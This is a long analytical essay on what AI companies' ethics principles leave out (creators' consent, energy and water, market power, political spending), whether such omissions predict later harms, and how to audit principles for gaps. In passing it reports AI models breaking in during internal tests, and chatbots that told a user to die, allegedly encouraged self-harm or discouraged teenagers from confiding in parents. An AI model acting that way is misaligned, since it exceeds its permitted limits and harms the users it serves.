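Authors whose books are used to train a model, and households near the data centre that runs it, may never use the product. Usage policies don't protect them, and most have no contract with the developer. Companies could still make commitments to them in their AI principles. Google's principles are the easiest to check for such commitments, because the full June 2018 text and its February 2025 replacement are both still online.

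### Creators

Google's 2018 AI commitments didn't include a promise to ask authors, artists or musicians before training on their work, or to pay them. Its promise to give "opportunity for notice and consent" was about personal data. Google also said it would try to avoid unjust effects on people, but that promise was about discrimination, particularly in relation to characteristics such as race, gender and income.

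Google was already using creators' work before it published its AI principles. In 2016 The Guardian reported that Google researchers had trained a language model on about 11,000 self-published novels without telling the authors. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, objected, and Google replied that its use of the books was fair use, the US doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Four months after publishing its principles, Google released BERT, a language model trained on Wikipedia and the same collection of novels.

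Google knew that some authors objected, but it had good legal reason to think it didn't need their consent, because in 2015 an appeals court had ruled that scanning millions of books for its search engine was fair use. Few critics of AI ethics had noticed the issue of payment or consent for creators either. It was missing from both the 22 issues Hagendorff looked for in 2019 and the accompanying discussion of omissions.

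The copyright lawsuits came later. *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI companies in United States* (2025), a running count by the copyright blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, listed 65 cases on 5 December 2025. By 29 August 2026 the blog counted 138. Most depend on fair use, which judges decide by weighing four factors. The two that matter most here are whether the copier made something new with a different purpose, and whether the copying harms the market for the original.

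Courts have ruled both ways. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, summarised the three main rulings in July, and one of them has since survived an appeal.

| Case | Ruling on fair use | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence | Not fair use to train a legal search engine on a competitor's case summaries | Upheld on appeal in September |
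| Bartz v. Anthropic | Training on books was fair use, but building a library of pirated copies was not | Settled for $1.5 billion |
| Kadrey v. Meta | Meta won because the authors had argued their case badly, though the judge thought such training usually unlawful | Other issues still to go to trial |
| Authors and news publishers v. OpenAI and Microsoft | None yet | Both sides have asked for judgment without a trial |

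The Ross decision was the first by a US appeals court on AI training, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). Its reach is uncertain, because Ross's product found existing court opinions and didn't write anything. The court stressed that the case wasn't about generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, but copyright lawyers expect others to test its reasoning in the generative cases almost immediately.

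The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explained that the trial judge counted harm to a potential market for AI training data against Ross, whether or not Thomson Reuters had ever used its data that way. If other courts adopted this reasoning, almost all unlicensed training would count as harmful, because the copier always avoids paying for a licence. The judges in the Anthropic and Meta cases both rejected the argument. A market for training licences exists only if the law requires a licence, so lost licence fees can't prove that the law requires one.

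Anthropic's settlement compensates authors and publishers because the company took millions of books from pirate websites. The judge had found the training itself lawful. According to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), the company will pay about $3,000 for each of some 482,000 books, and authors or publishers had claimed 91% of them by July. The two sides expected the first payments to go out in the week of 23 November, according to PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2026). At an assumed $20 a copy, Anthropic could have bought all those books for less than $10 million. An author whose book Anthropic bought and scanned gets nothing from the settlement.

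The next big ruling will probably come in the case against OpenAI and Microsoft. In late October, dozens of outside groups and individuals asked to file briefs, according to PayAuthors' *Amicus briefs pile up on summary judgment in the OpenAI cases* (2026). Midjourney, an image generator that Disney is suing, and Runway, which makes video tools, supported OpenAI and Microsoft. Law professors and some AI start-ups supported the authors and publishers.

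Companies can get consent and pay for it when a few owners control most of the material. Warner Music settled with the AI music company Udio in November 2025 and licensed its music for a new service (Copyhype, 2025). By August 2026, two of the three major record labels had settled with Udio. Negotiating with hundreds of thousands of novelists would be much harder, and few of them would have any leverage without a lawsuit.

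The 2025 revision of Google's *Our AI Principles* added a commitment to "respecting intellectual property rights". ConductAtlas' *Respect intellectual property rights in AI* records that the phrase was still there on 24 September 2026 and that 250 of the 343 platforms it tracks have a similar provision. But a company that believes training is fair use can promise to respect copyright and still train without a licence. The same revision dropped the words "notice and consent", so the current principles don't mention consent, even for personal data.

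Companies discuss the lawsuits more frankly with their investors. Alphabet, Google's parent, used to tell shareholders that Google "may" be subject to such claims, and now writes that it is "and will continue to be". PayAuthors' *Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic tell investors the AI copyright claims are* (2026) found that the other three companies also describe the suits in their filings. These filings cover what the claims might cost the companies and leave out what the companies owe creators, so they don't fill the gap in the ethics commitments.

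Cost is the best explanation for this gap today. A company that promised to seek consent would have to pay for licences, and plaintiffs could quote the promise in court. Cost explains the 2018 text less well, because Google had recently won in court and did not face a wave of lawsuits.

### Energy and water

Google's 2018 AI principles listed energy among the fields that AI would transform, and the company introduced them with the example of two high-school students building AI sensors to predict wildfires. The principles set no limit on the electricity or water that Google's own AI could use. Hagendorff found the same pattern in other guidelines, which stressed that AI could help build a sustainable society but left out AI's own environmental footprint. Later surveys also found this gap.

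Google probably did not leave energy out of its 2018 AI principles to avoid the subject. It had just announced that it had bought enough renewable energy to match all the electricity it used in 2017, which would have looked good in a list of principles. It made its energy commitments separately, pledging in 2020 to run on carbon-free energy at every hour of the day by 2030. In 2021 it pledged to reach net-zero emissions and replenish 120% of the fresh water it consumes, also by 2030. Microsoft promised in 2020 to be carbon negative by 2030, meaning it would remove more carbon than it emits. These pledges have numbers and deadlines, which AI principles almost never do, and both companies report on their progress every year.

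For Google and Microsoft, the best explanation is that another document covers energy and water. The next question is how well those documents cover them now that AI has changed the amounts involved. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of global consumption, and expected the figure to reach about 945 by 2030. In the United States, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory put the share at 4.4% in 2023 and projected between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. It also estimated that US data centres directly consumed 66 billion litres of water in 2023, and that the power plants supplying them consumed roughly twelve times as much. These totals cover all data centres, so AI accounts for only part of them, though the International Energy Agency named it as the main reason for the growth it expected.

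The companies' footprints have grown despite the pledges. Google reported in 2024 that its emissions were 48% higher than in 2019, and attributed the rise mainly to data-centre electricity and supply-chain emissions. Microsoft reported in 2025 that its emissions had risen 23% since 2020. Neither company has missed its target yet, since both have until 2030. Both published these unflattering figures themselves.

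A company can meet its pledge and still leave its neighbours worse off, because the pledges count company-wide totals. Suppose Larkfield, the invented company, takes a billion litres of water from a dry county and pays for projects that restore 1.2 billion litres in another river basin. It has met a 120% target, but the county is still a billion litres short. Similarly, Larkfield can buy enough wind power to match all its electricity use while the local utility builds new power lines and charges households for part of the cost.

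Companies can also choose which figures to publish. In August 2025 Google reported that a typical text prompt to its Gemini model used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and about five drops of water. The figures were useful, and small enough to reassure users. But they left out the energy used to train the model, and Google didn't say how many prompts it handles, so nobody could calculate Gemini's total use from them.

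Local opposition has grown quickly. In May 2026 people demonstrated at the Utah state capitol against a planned data centre, and WYSU (2026) reported Americans' growing unease about AI's effect on energy bills. The Texas Tribune (2026) described an "explosion" of data centres in Texas that use large amounts of power and water. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the day of the November midterm elections. Such measures probably reach the ballot mostly where residents have already organised against a project, so the results are better evidence of opinion in those places than in the whole country.

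Some companies have responded with promises closer to what residents are asking for. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay enough for its electricity that its data centres wouldn't raise residents' bills, and to replenish more water than it uses in the places where it builds. These promises, too, are separate from its AI principles.

Google's revised principles still don't mention the company's environmental footprint. Its latest progress report on responsible AI instead credits wider access to AI with driving progress in "environmental resilience", according to Digital Watch's *Google outlines progress in responsible AI development*. Google's promises about energy are in its environmental reports. Separate reporting explains the omission less well for a developer that rents its computing, because the electricity and water may appear only in the cloud company's accounts.

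### Market power

Google's 2018 AI principles didn't mention competition. They came closest in a list of factors for judging a technology's uses, including whether it was "unique or more generally available", but this was about limiting harmful applications. Six weeks after Google published the principles, the European Commission fined it €4.34 billion for using its Android phone software to protect its search engine. In its 2025 principles, Google promises to foster a "vibrant ecosystem" that helps others build tools, but this doesn't limit Google itself.

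OpenAI's 2018 charter is a rare example of an ethics commitment that addresses concentration of power. OpenAI committed to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", and to stop competing with another careful project if it came close to building artificial general intelligence first. But the charter was about control over a future technology and didn't address market share, exclusive contracts or lobbying. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's mapping showed that laws and policies rarely fill the gap.

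Competition cases now deal directly with AI. In August 2024 a US judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In September 2025 he barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine and its Gemini app, partly because he saw AI chatbots as possible rivals to search, but he did not make it sell its Chrome browser. Google appealed. In January 2025 FTC staff reported on OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google. They found that the AI developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services.

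In December 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google uses publishers' articles to generate AI answers in search without paying them fairly, and whether publishers can refuse only by giving up their place in the search results. A publisher that depends on Google for readers can't easily say no, so a promise to ask for consent wouldn't help much without some limit on market power.

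Existing law is a fair explanation for the silence on competition. Antitrust law applies to Google whatever it promises, and courts can impose remedies that no company would adopt voluntarily. Lawyers also have good reason to keep the word "dominance" out of company documents. But antitrust cases are slow. The US government sued Google over search in 2020, and a judge first ordered remedies almost five years later.

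### Political spending

Campaign money is harder to explain this way. In the United States, most of it goes through super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI-focused super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections, according to Stan.

Two networks did most of the spending. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state AI laws. *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (Axios, 2026) reports that the network and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million by April. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief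 executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the Public First network, and that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not go to elections. Even with that condition, the gift may free the nonprofit to spend other donations on campaigns.

Meta put $45 million into a super PAC that fights state AI bills and $65 million into two others, one for each party, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026).

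A company's promise to stay out of elections might not cover its executives' personal donations. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna, each gave Leading the Future $12.5 million in 2025, according to NOTUS, and have remained among its biggest donors. Such a promise by OpenAI wouldn't have stopped these personal gifts, though one by Meta would have covered Meta's own spending.

Cost doesn't explain why AI principles leave out campaign funding, because a company that promised not to fund campaigns would save money. But it would give up influence over the rules it has to follow. Google and Microsoft describe their political giving on separate pages, and super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission. Voters can learn from these disclosures who paid, but not why. The Texas Tribune found that AI-funded groups in Texas ran advertisements that didn't mention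 AI.

The spending also weakens one innocent explanation for omissions, that a company can reasonably leave a subject out of its principles because the law covers it. That explanation is less convincing if the company's executives or investors are paying to change the law. The clearest example is the 2026 congressional campaign of Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act on frontier AI. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him.

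Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In the general election, Leading the Future spent mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". By then, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

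## Whether omissions predict later harms

Google's AI principles of 2018 left out authors, competition and the company's own use of electricity. AI companies have since faced copyright lawsuits, antitrust rulings and protests against data centres. These matches don't show that omissions predict trouble, because anyone who picks examples in 2026 already knows what trouble arose and can look for a gap to match it. A fair test also has to count the gaps that led to nothing and the trouble that arose in areas the commitments covered.

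### Setting up a fair test

To test whether omissions predict later harms, a researcher should start with the text as it stood on one date, because companies rewrite their commitments after a scandal and a later version would hide the original gap. The list of areas to check has to come from another source, such as the 24 risk types that the MIT AI Risk Initiative uses, since a list taken from the text itself would have no gaps. Someone then codes each area as covered or omitted, ideally without knowing what happened next. The researcher also decides in advance what counts as trouble, such as a lawsuit or an entry in a public database of AI incidents, and how many years to allow for it. The researcher then compares the share of omitted areas that had trouble with the share of covered areas that did.

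Suppose Larkfield, the invented company, published principles in 2018 that omit 14 of the 24 areas. By 2026, 12 of the 24 have become controversial, including 7 that the principles omitted. A critic could truthfully write that most of Larkfield's controversies came from areas its principles omitted.

| | Later controversial | Stayed quiet | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted areas | 7 | 7 | 14 | 50% |
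| Covered areas | 5 | 5 | 10 | 50% |

But the omitted areas were no more likely than the covered ones to become controversial. They accounted for 58% of the controversies because they made up 58% of the list. The critic has made a base-rate error by judging the first figure without checking the second. This mistake is easy to make about AI principles because omissions are so common. Company documents left out about half the topics in the comparison by Schiff and colleagues, so about half of all controversies would fall in omitted areas even if companies had chosen their topics at random.

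Luck also matters when the list is this short. If controversies hit 12 of the 24 areas at random, 9 or more of those 12 would be among the 14 omitted areas about one time in nine. With exactly 9, 64% of the omitted areas would have a controversy, against 30% of the others, a gap that looks large. Ten or more would be omitted areas only about one time in 55. A test would therefore need many companies' principles, or a very lopsided result, to show much.

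The definition of trouble can also determine the answer in advance. If one critical newspaper article counts as trouble, nearly every area of AI qualifies and both rates approach 100%.

### What companies had told their investors

Nobody appears to have tested this on ethics principles. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) came closest by comparing AI incidents with securities filings, the reports that publicly traded companies must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Companies have to describe their material risks in these filings, meaning risks a reasonable investor would probably think important, and they can be liable for misleading statements.

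The researchers collected 9,001 incidents, dated January 2016 to September 2026, from three public databases. They also collected 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had supplied or used the AI systems involved. Language models sorted the incidents and the risks named in the filings into the 24 MIT risk types. The main model agreed closely with a human coder on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filings from both before and after the event, so the researchers could check whether it had named that type of risk beforehand and whether it did so in its next filing.

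Two Google examples from November 2024 show how incidents are matched to the risks named in company filings. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and Alphabet's filings before and after the incident both named that type of risk. Changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%, and neither filing named that type of harm.

| | Named at the next filing | Not named at the next filing |
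|---|---|---|
| Named before the incident | 845 (44.5%) | 7 (0.4%) |
| Not named before the incident | 99 (5.2%) | 950 (50.0%) |

Half of the incidents were of a type that the company never named. Filings named the risk type for 67% of system failures, in which a system breaks down, makes errors or comes under attack. They named it for only 2% of what the study calls social system harms, which are disinformation and surveillance, damage to the information ecosystem, and the centralisation of power.

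Allmendinger and colleagues attribute the gap to who can make the company pay. A crash or security breach costs the company money directly. People whose privacy a company violates can often complain or sue. Filings named the risk in just under half of privacy and discrimination incidents. Disinformation harms the public at large, so hardly anyone has a claim. Fraud fits this explanation too, and 42% of fraud incidents were of a type the company never named. In most of them a third party misused the system, for instance to run scam ads with faked videos on Facebook. The victims bore the loss, and American law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post.

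A company that lists many risks will match many of its incidents by chance, which could explain the pattern. To test this, the researchers randomly shuffled the risk types among a company's incidents from the same year and repeated this 1,000 times. The shuffled data show how much coverage each kind of incident would get if filings covered every kind of harm equally well.

| Share of incidents whose risk type the company had already named | System failures | Social system harms |
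|---|---|---|
| Expected after shuffling | 54% | 29% |
| Observed, all companies | 62% | 1% |
| Observed, Alphabet | 66% | 0% |
| Observed, Meta | 61% | 4% |
| Observed, Microsoft | 60% | 0% |

The observed gap is 61 percentage points, compared with 25 after shuffling. The shuffled gap presumably arises because system failures cluster at companies and in years with fuller filings. Most of the difference between the two gaps comes from the social harms, which appear in the filings far less often than chance would predict. Coverage of system failures is only 8 points better than chance.

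The gap was still 52 points within the 13 companies that had both kinds of incident, which also makes it less likely that a few firms with unusual businesses drive the result. Amazon and Apple named almost no incidents of either kind in advance.

The figures depend on how finely the researchers divide the risks. When they used seven broad domains instead of the 24 types, companies had never named the domain of 42% of the incidents, and the figure for social harms fell from 98% to 58%. The finer division is probably better, because the broad one counts a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers as a warning about damage to the information ecosystem. But even the finer division is generous to companies. It counted an incident in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot made things up as covered because a filing had warned that "AI algorithms may be flawed."

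Companies' filings have also become much fuller. The share of incidents whose risk type the company never named fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. For incidents of discrimination or toxic content that demeaned whole groups, it fell from 85% before 2024 to 3% since then. For social system harms, it fell only from 99% to 96%.

Companies mostly didn't learn to name AI risks from their own mistakes. The researchers counted 972 times a company began naming a type of risk, and only 6% came within a year of a similar incident of its own. The share of companies naming any AI harm rose from 13% at the end of 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, to 57% by the third quarter of 2026, and companies began naming many of the risk types at about the same time.

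The study identifies harms that companies leave out of their securities filings, not their ethics principles, and it doesn't show that leaving out a harm causes it. Filings exist to protect investors, so a company that omits harms to the public may still be following the rules. Companies make broader commitments in their ethics principles. Google's 2018 list, for example, opened with a commitment to be socially beneficial, and a company could address disinformation in its principles without ever mentioning it to shareholders. The sample also excludes private companies such as OpenAI, which has more recorded incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

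The results also don't show that unnamed risks are more dangerous than named ones, because the study starts from incidents and works backwards, as Larkfield's critic did. The 50% figure has to be compared with a base rate, which can be roughly estimated from the study's data. At the end of 2022, no type of risk appeared in the filings of more than 10% of the companies, so companies had omitted more than 90% of the possible combinations of company and risk. Yet only 72% of the incidents before 2023 were of a type that the company had not named beforehand. Taken at face value, harm was more common where companies had given a warning. Much of this is due to Tesla, which has warned investors about crashes since 2016 and has had many of them. Most of the 328 companies had few incidents and wrote little about AI. The comparison is crude, but its result is the opposite of what we would expect if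 omissions predicted harm.

### Guidelines and model cards against incident records

In *AI Ethics Issues in Real World*, Wei and Zhou (2022) sorted 150 AI incidents from 2010 to 2021 into eight kinds of ethical issue and compared them with the three principles that Jobin and colleagues had found most often in ethics guidelines: transparency, fairness and the avoidance of harm. The issues matched the principles well. Poor performance, which Wei and Zhou partly blamed on a lack of transparency, appeared in 48 incidents, racial discrimination in 38 and threats to physical safety in 32. They concluded that the guidelines cover the right subjects but are too vague to apply.

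However, Wei and Zhou chose only the three most common principles, so they tested whether harms occur in areas that guidelines cover and learned nothing about the areas they omit. Some of their data are still relevant to omissions. In 14 of the 150 incidents, companies such as Starbucks and Amazon used AI to monitor or evaluate their staff, a practice that none of the 13 sets of company policies in the AIR 2024 review addressed. Most guidelines also date from after 2016, so some of the incidents came first and may have inspired the principles that they now seem to confirm.

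A larger comparison used model cards, short documents in which developers describe a model and its limits. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, searched about 460,000 cards on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and used a language model to extract 37,401 mentions of risk. They compared these with 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database.

| Type of harm | Share of risks in model cards | Share of recorded incidents |
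|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| System faults and limits | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Fraud and other malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 4% |
| Over-reliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 2% |

Malicious use is the clearest gap, since it accounts for more than a fifth of the incidents but only one in 25 of the risks developers named. Bias and system faults, which developers write about most, make up just over half of the incidents, so the attention to them isn't misplaced.

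A model card describes a model but doesn't commit its developer to anything. Of the 64,116 cards with a section on risk, 52,983 kept the website's template text asking for the information, and many of the others copied another card. Developers who share small models also can't easily foresee which criminals will use them. The table gives shares rather than rates, so writing more about bias lowers the percentage for every other topic. The cards date from July 2024 and many of the incidents are older, so the comparison doesn't test whether omissions predict later harms.

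Rao and colleagues also looked at the risks that researchers describe. Social, economic and environmental harms made up 18% of these risks, compared with 4% of the incidents. They favour the explanation that such harms build up slowly and are hard to trace, so news organisations seldom report them as events. The gap could also mean that researchers worry too much.

News coverage affects all of this research. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), the two best-known databases, the AI Incident Database and a similar one called AIAAIC, draw mainly on news and trade media. The third source that Allmendinger and colleagues used, run by the OECD, groups news reports automatically. News outlets are more likely to report a single event, such as a robot injuring a warehouse worker, than a gradual change with many causes, such as a river falling a few centimetres a year partly because a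 data centre uses its water. They rarely report secret military uses. Commitments tend to leave out environmental harm and military uses, so a test that relies on incident databases will make omissions look safer than they are.

Asking experts which risks are serious, as Hung and colleagues did in their study of federal documents, can capture harms the press hasn't reported. But experts rate how vulnerable a sector is, not what has happened there, and they may get their ideas from the same literature as the people who write AI principles.

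### Eight years of hindsight

Texts from 2018 to 2023 are now old enough to check against later events. The table below sorts 13 areas into four groups. Most of the counts come from the 21 guidelines that Hagendorff coded in 2019, so they record what was missing at the time.

| Area | What the text covered | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| **Omitted, later contested** | | |
| Data workers' conditions | 1 of 21 guidelines, 2019 | Kenyan labellers' accounts of low pay and trauma, 2023 |
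| AI's energy use | 1 of 21 guidelines, 2019 | Votes against data centres, 2026 |
| Catastrophic risk | No guideline, by Hagendorff's count, 2019 | State laws on AI-caused catastrophe |
| Authors' consent | Absent from Google's principles, 2018 | 138 copyright cases by August 2026 |
| Models in internal testing | OpenAI's framework counted only outside release as deployment, 2023 | Break-ins during tests, disclosed in 2026 |
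| Chatbots and children | A passing mention of children in most national strategies, 2020 | Meta's leaked rules, 2025, and state lawsuits, 2026 |
| **Covered, still contested** | | |
| Bias | 17 of 21 guidelines, 2019 | The largest group of incidents in Rao and colleagues' count |
| Privacy | 17 of 21 guidelines, 2019 | Continuing incidents, fines and lawsuits |
| Weapons | On Google's list of work it would not do, 2018 | Staff protests over military contracts, 2024 |
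| **Omitted, mostly quiet** | | |
| Machine consciousness | No guideline, 2019 | Debate among researchers, little recorded harm |
| Whom a driverless car should hit if it can't avoid a crash | No guideline, 2019 | Disputes about crashes and blocked roads instead |
| Cultural differences in design | 2 of 21 guidelines, 2019 | Little public dispute |
| **Covered, mostly quiet** | | |
| Links between science and policy | 10 of 21 guidelines, 2019 | Little public dispute |

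Harm followed in six of the nine omitted areas and three of the four covered ones. Neither proportion means much, because the rows were chosen with the outcomes already known. But both groups include areas with and without later harm, so omissions don't always lead to harm and coverage doesn't always prevent it.

The count depends on how issues are divided. Hagendorff treated labelling work and energy as a single issue, "hidden costs". The table splits it in two, which adds a case to the first group without any new evidence. Splitting privacy into facial recognition, data leaks and location tracking would likewise add cases to the covered areas.

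Bias and privacy are the strongest cases against reading too much into coverage. Almost every survey finds them among the most common topics in AI principles. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes a review of national and regional AI strategies in which privacy was the human right that governments mentioned most, followed by equality and non-discrimination. Very few of the strategies analysed the effect of AI on those rights in any depth. A text can therefore cover an area and still do very little about it, so coding each area only as covered or omitted will miss much of what matters.

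Hindsight also makes the omitted areas look more obvious than they were. In 2019 Hagendorff found that the guidelines left out machine consciousness and existential threats from AI. He suggested that both might be missing because most of the people who wrote the guidelines came from computer science, where experts generally considered the idea of very powerful AI "rather absurd". Existential threats became a political issue within a few years and machine consciousness so far has not, but a reader could not have predicted that difference from the guidelines.

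### Chatbots and children

Children are a better case for prediction, because the gap was on record years before the controversy. In *What do national AI strategies say about children?*, Penagos (2020) reviewed 20 national strategies for UNICEF. Most mentioned children only in passing, and one had no meaningful mention of them. Governments that did discuss children usually wrote about education and preparing them for work, and generally left out protection from abuse and exploitation. UNICEF's *AI for children* reports the same about major ethical guidelines. In a UN News interview, *Digital Child's Play* (2021), a UNICEF specialist said the same of corporate policies.

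At the time, harm to users' mental health was rarely recorded as an AI problem. It appears in only 4 of the 150 incidents that Wei and Zhou analysed, the fewest of their eight issues. One of the four involved a bot that posted on Reddit using GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. UNICEF's researchers had identified who was missing from the rules, though they did not foresee companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance.

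In August 2025 Reuters reported on "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that told staff and contractors how the company's chatbots could behave. According to the report as carried by Global News (*Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*), the standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved them. The standards did limit sexual descriptions of children under 13.

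After Reuters asked about the document, Meta confirmed that it was genuine and removed the passages on flirting and romantic roleplay with children. A spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages were erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies, which he said prohibited content that sexualises children. He admitted that enforcement had been uneven. Meta declined to release the revised version.

This case is hard to code. On Stone's account, Meta's policies covered the sexualisation of children, so the harm arose in a covered area. The failure was an override, because the standards that staff worked from allowed what the policies ruled out. But a tester who listed "children's emotional attachment to chatbots" as a separate area would probably have found that most commitments of the time omitted it. The same standards also contained an ordinary carve-out, which banned hate speech but let the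 chatbot write statements demeaning people for characteristics such as race. Outsiders could not have found the override or the carve-out by reading Meta's public commitments.

Senator Edward Markey had already warned Meta about AI chatbots in a September 2023 letter to Mark Zuckerberg, according to a letter his office published after the Reuters report. The later letter also cites a survey by Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children's media, in which 72% of teenagers had used a companion chatbot at least once. With use that widespread, some harm was likely whatever the companies' rules contained.

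In October 2026 at least eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws (Associated Press, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). They allege that ChatGPT has encouraged users to kill themselves or hurt others, and Arizona alleges that it has sometimes discouraged teenagers from confiding in their parents. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into the product. In August it introduced a version for teenagers with stronger safeguards around suicide and sexual conversations, but Common Sense Media found that some of these safeguards don't work as intended.

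These are allegations, and a surge of lawsuits is better evidence of controversy than of harm. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Ambrose (2026) counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety, warns of a "moral panic" that could cut children off from useful tools, and asks legislators to concentrate on documented harms. UNICEF, which has pressed for more protection, agrees that evidence is lacking on how AI affects children's social, emotional and cognitive development. The omission of children seems to have predicted a controversy, but how much harm lies behind it isn't yet known.

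### Exposure, and controversies that create coverage

An organisation's exposure to an area can make omissions correlate with either more harm or less. Tesla had named the relevant risk before 93% of its recorded incidents, the highest share among the companies with the most coverage. The company sells cars with driver-assistance software, so it has both crashes and a reason to warn investors about them. A company with no military customers can leave out military use indefinitely without controversy.

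If self-interest explains some omissions, the bias runs the other way. A company would then leave out the areas where it is most active, and would also have the most incidents there. Even if incidents occurred in 71% of omitted areas and only 20% of covered ones, that wouldn't prove that the missing promises caused them. The result could still be useful to someone who only wants to know where to look for problems.

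To separate the effects, a researcher would compare organisations with similar exposure. If two companies' companion chatbots each had 10 million teenage users, and only one company had published specific rules for minors before launch, the difference in serious complaints per million users would be evidence about the value of the rules. Rao and colleagues, Wei and Zhou, and Allmendinger and colleagues all lacked figures of this kind. Companies seldom publish how many people use each feature, let alone their ages.

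Controversy can also lead to commitments. Google wrote its 2018 list of unacceptable military and surveillance work because of the protests over Project Maven. Anyone who tested for later harms starting from that list would record military use as covered first and contested afterwards, although the dispute came first. Rules on children are developing in the same way. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that New York's law, signed on 28 October and effective on 1 January, bars chatbots from using a dozen kinds of "unsafe AI companion features" with anyone under 18. In September California passed a law requiring developers to assess the risks to children and submit to an independent audit. A survey of commitments made in 2027 will probably find children well covered, and anyone who compares it with incidents from 2025 will wrongly conclude that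 harm arises where the rules are most detailed.

In the filings study, companies had 1,049 incidents of a type they hadn't named as a risk, and they added that type by the next filing in only 9% of cases. The figure was 34% for incidents involving the devaluation of people's work and culture, 25% for fraud, 21% for employment, and zero for disinformation and for damage to the information ecosystem. So a company is most likely to add a risk after an incident when that kind of incident can harm the company itself.

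Covering a topic in a commitment can also raise the number of recorded incidents, because a company that has rules about something is more likely to look for breaches. Anthropic found the four break-ins by its models by searching its own records, and a company that never searched would have recorded fewer incidents.

A company that pays to settle a controversy has its own reason to want competitors to adopt the resulting rules. In August 2026 Meta agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement over social media addiction. The measures didn't bind its competitors, and according to the Associated Press, Meta quickly urged them to adopt similar ones.

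## How to audit a set of principles for gaps

A gap audit compares what an organisation's commitments cover with what the organisation does. Most of the evidence is public, so a journalist, a union or a university class can carry one out without the company's help. It has seven steps:

1. Collect every version of the commitments and every document that can override them.
2. Choose a reference list of risks, affected people and stages of development.
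3. Code each clause against the list.
4. Rate the organisation's exposure in each area.
5. Record the reason for each omission.
6. Publish the results, with the evidence for every score.
7. Repeat the audit when something important changes.

### Collecting the documents

A subject missing from a company's principles may appear in its usage policy, supplier code or environmental report, as Google's energy targets do, so the auditor collects all of these. The auditor also collects anything that can override them, such as service agreements, order forms, government purchasing clauses and any contracts disclosed in lawsuits. The auditor dates each copy because companies replace their web pages.

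Reading only one version of a set of commitments can lead an auditor to the wrong conclusion. The July 2023 version of the White House commitments covered only models beyond the industry frontier. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the September version, which eight more companies signed, covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. An auditor with only the July text would conclude that a smaller developer such as Cohere had promised almost nothing about its models, when the September version applied to its next, stronger model.

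The auditor will not be able to read some overrides. If a company has announced a classified contract, as Google did in 2026, the auditor should list it as unread and treat every score it could affect as provisional.

### Choosing what to look for

An auditor can start with the 24 risk types of the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which are public and have been used by other researchers. These types describe harms from AI systems, so harms to the people who label a developer's data fit only loosely, under declining job quality. The auditor therefore needs a second list, of the people affected: customers, the people customers use the system on, employees, contract workers, creators, children, neighbours of data centres and the wider public. A third list covers the stages of an AI system's life, from data collection through training and internal testing to release and use. CSET and its MIT partners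 also code documents by stage and by actor.

Combining 24 risks, eight groups of people and five stages gives 960 possible areas, which is far too many to audit. The auditor might keep 30, and should choose them before reading the company's text, because someone who has just read a long passage on bias will tend to add bias to the list.

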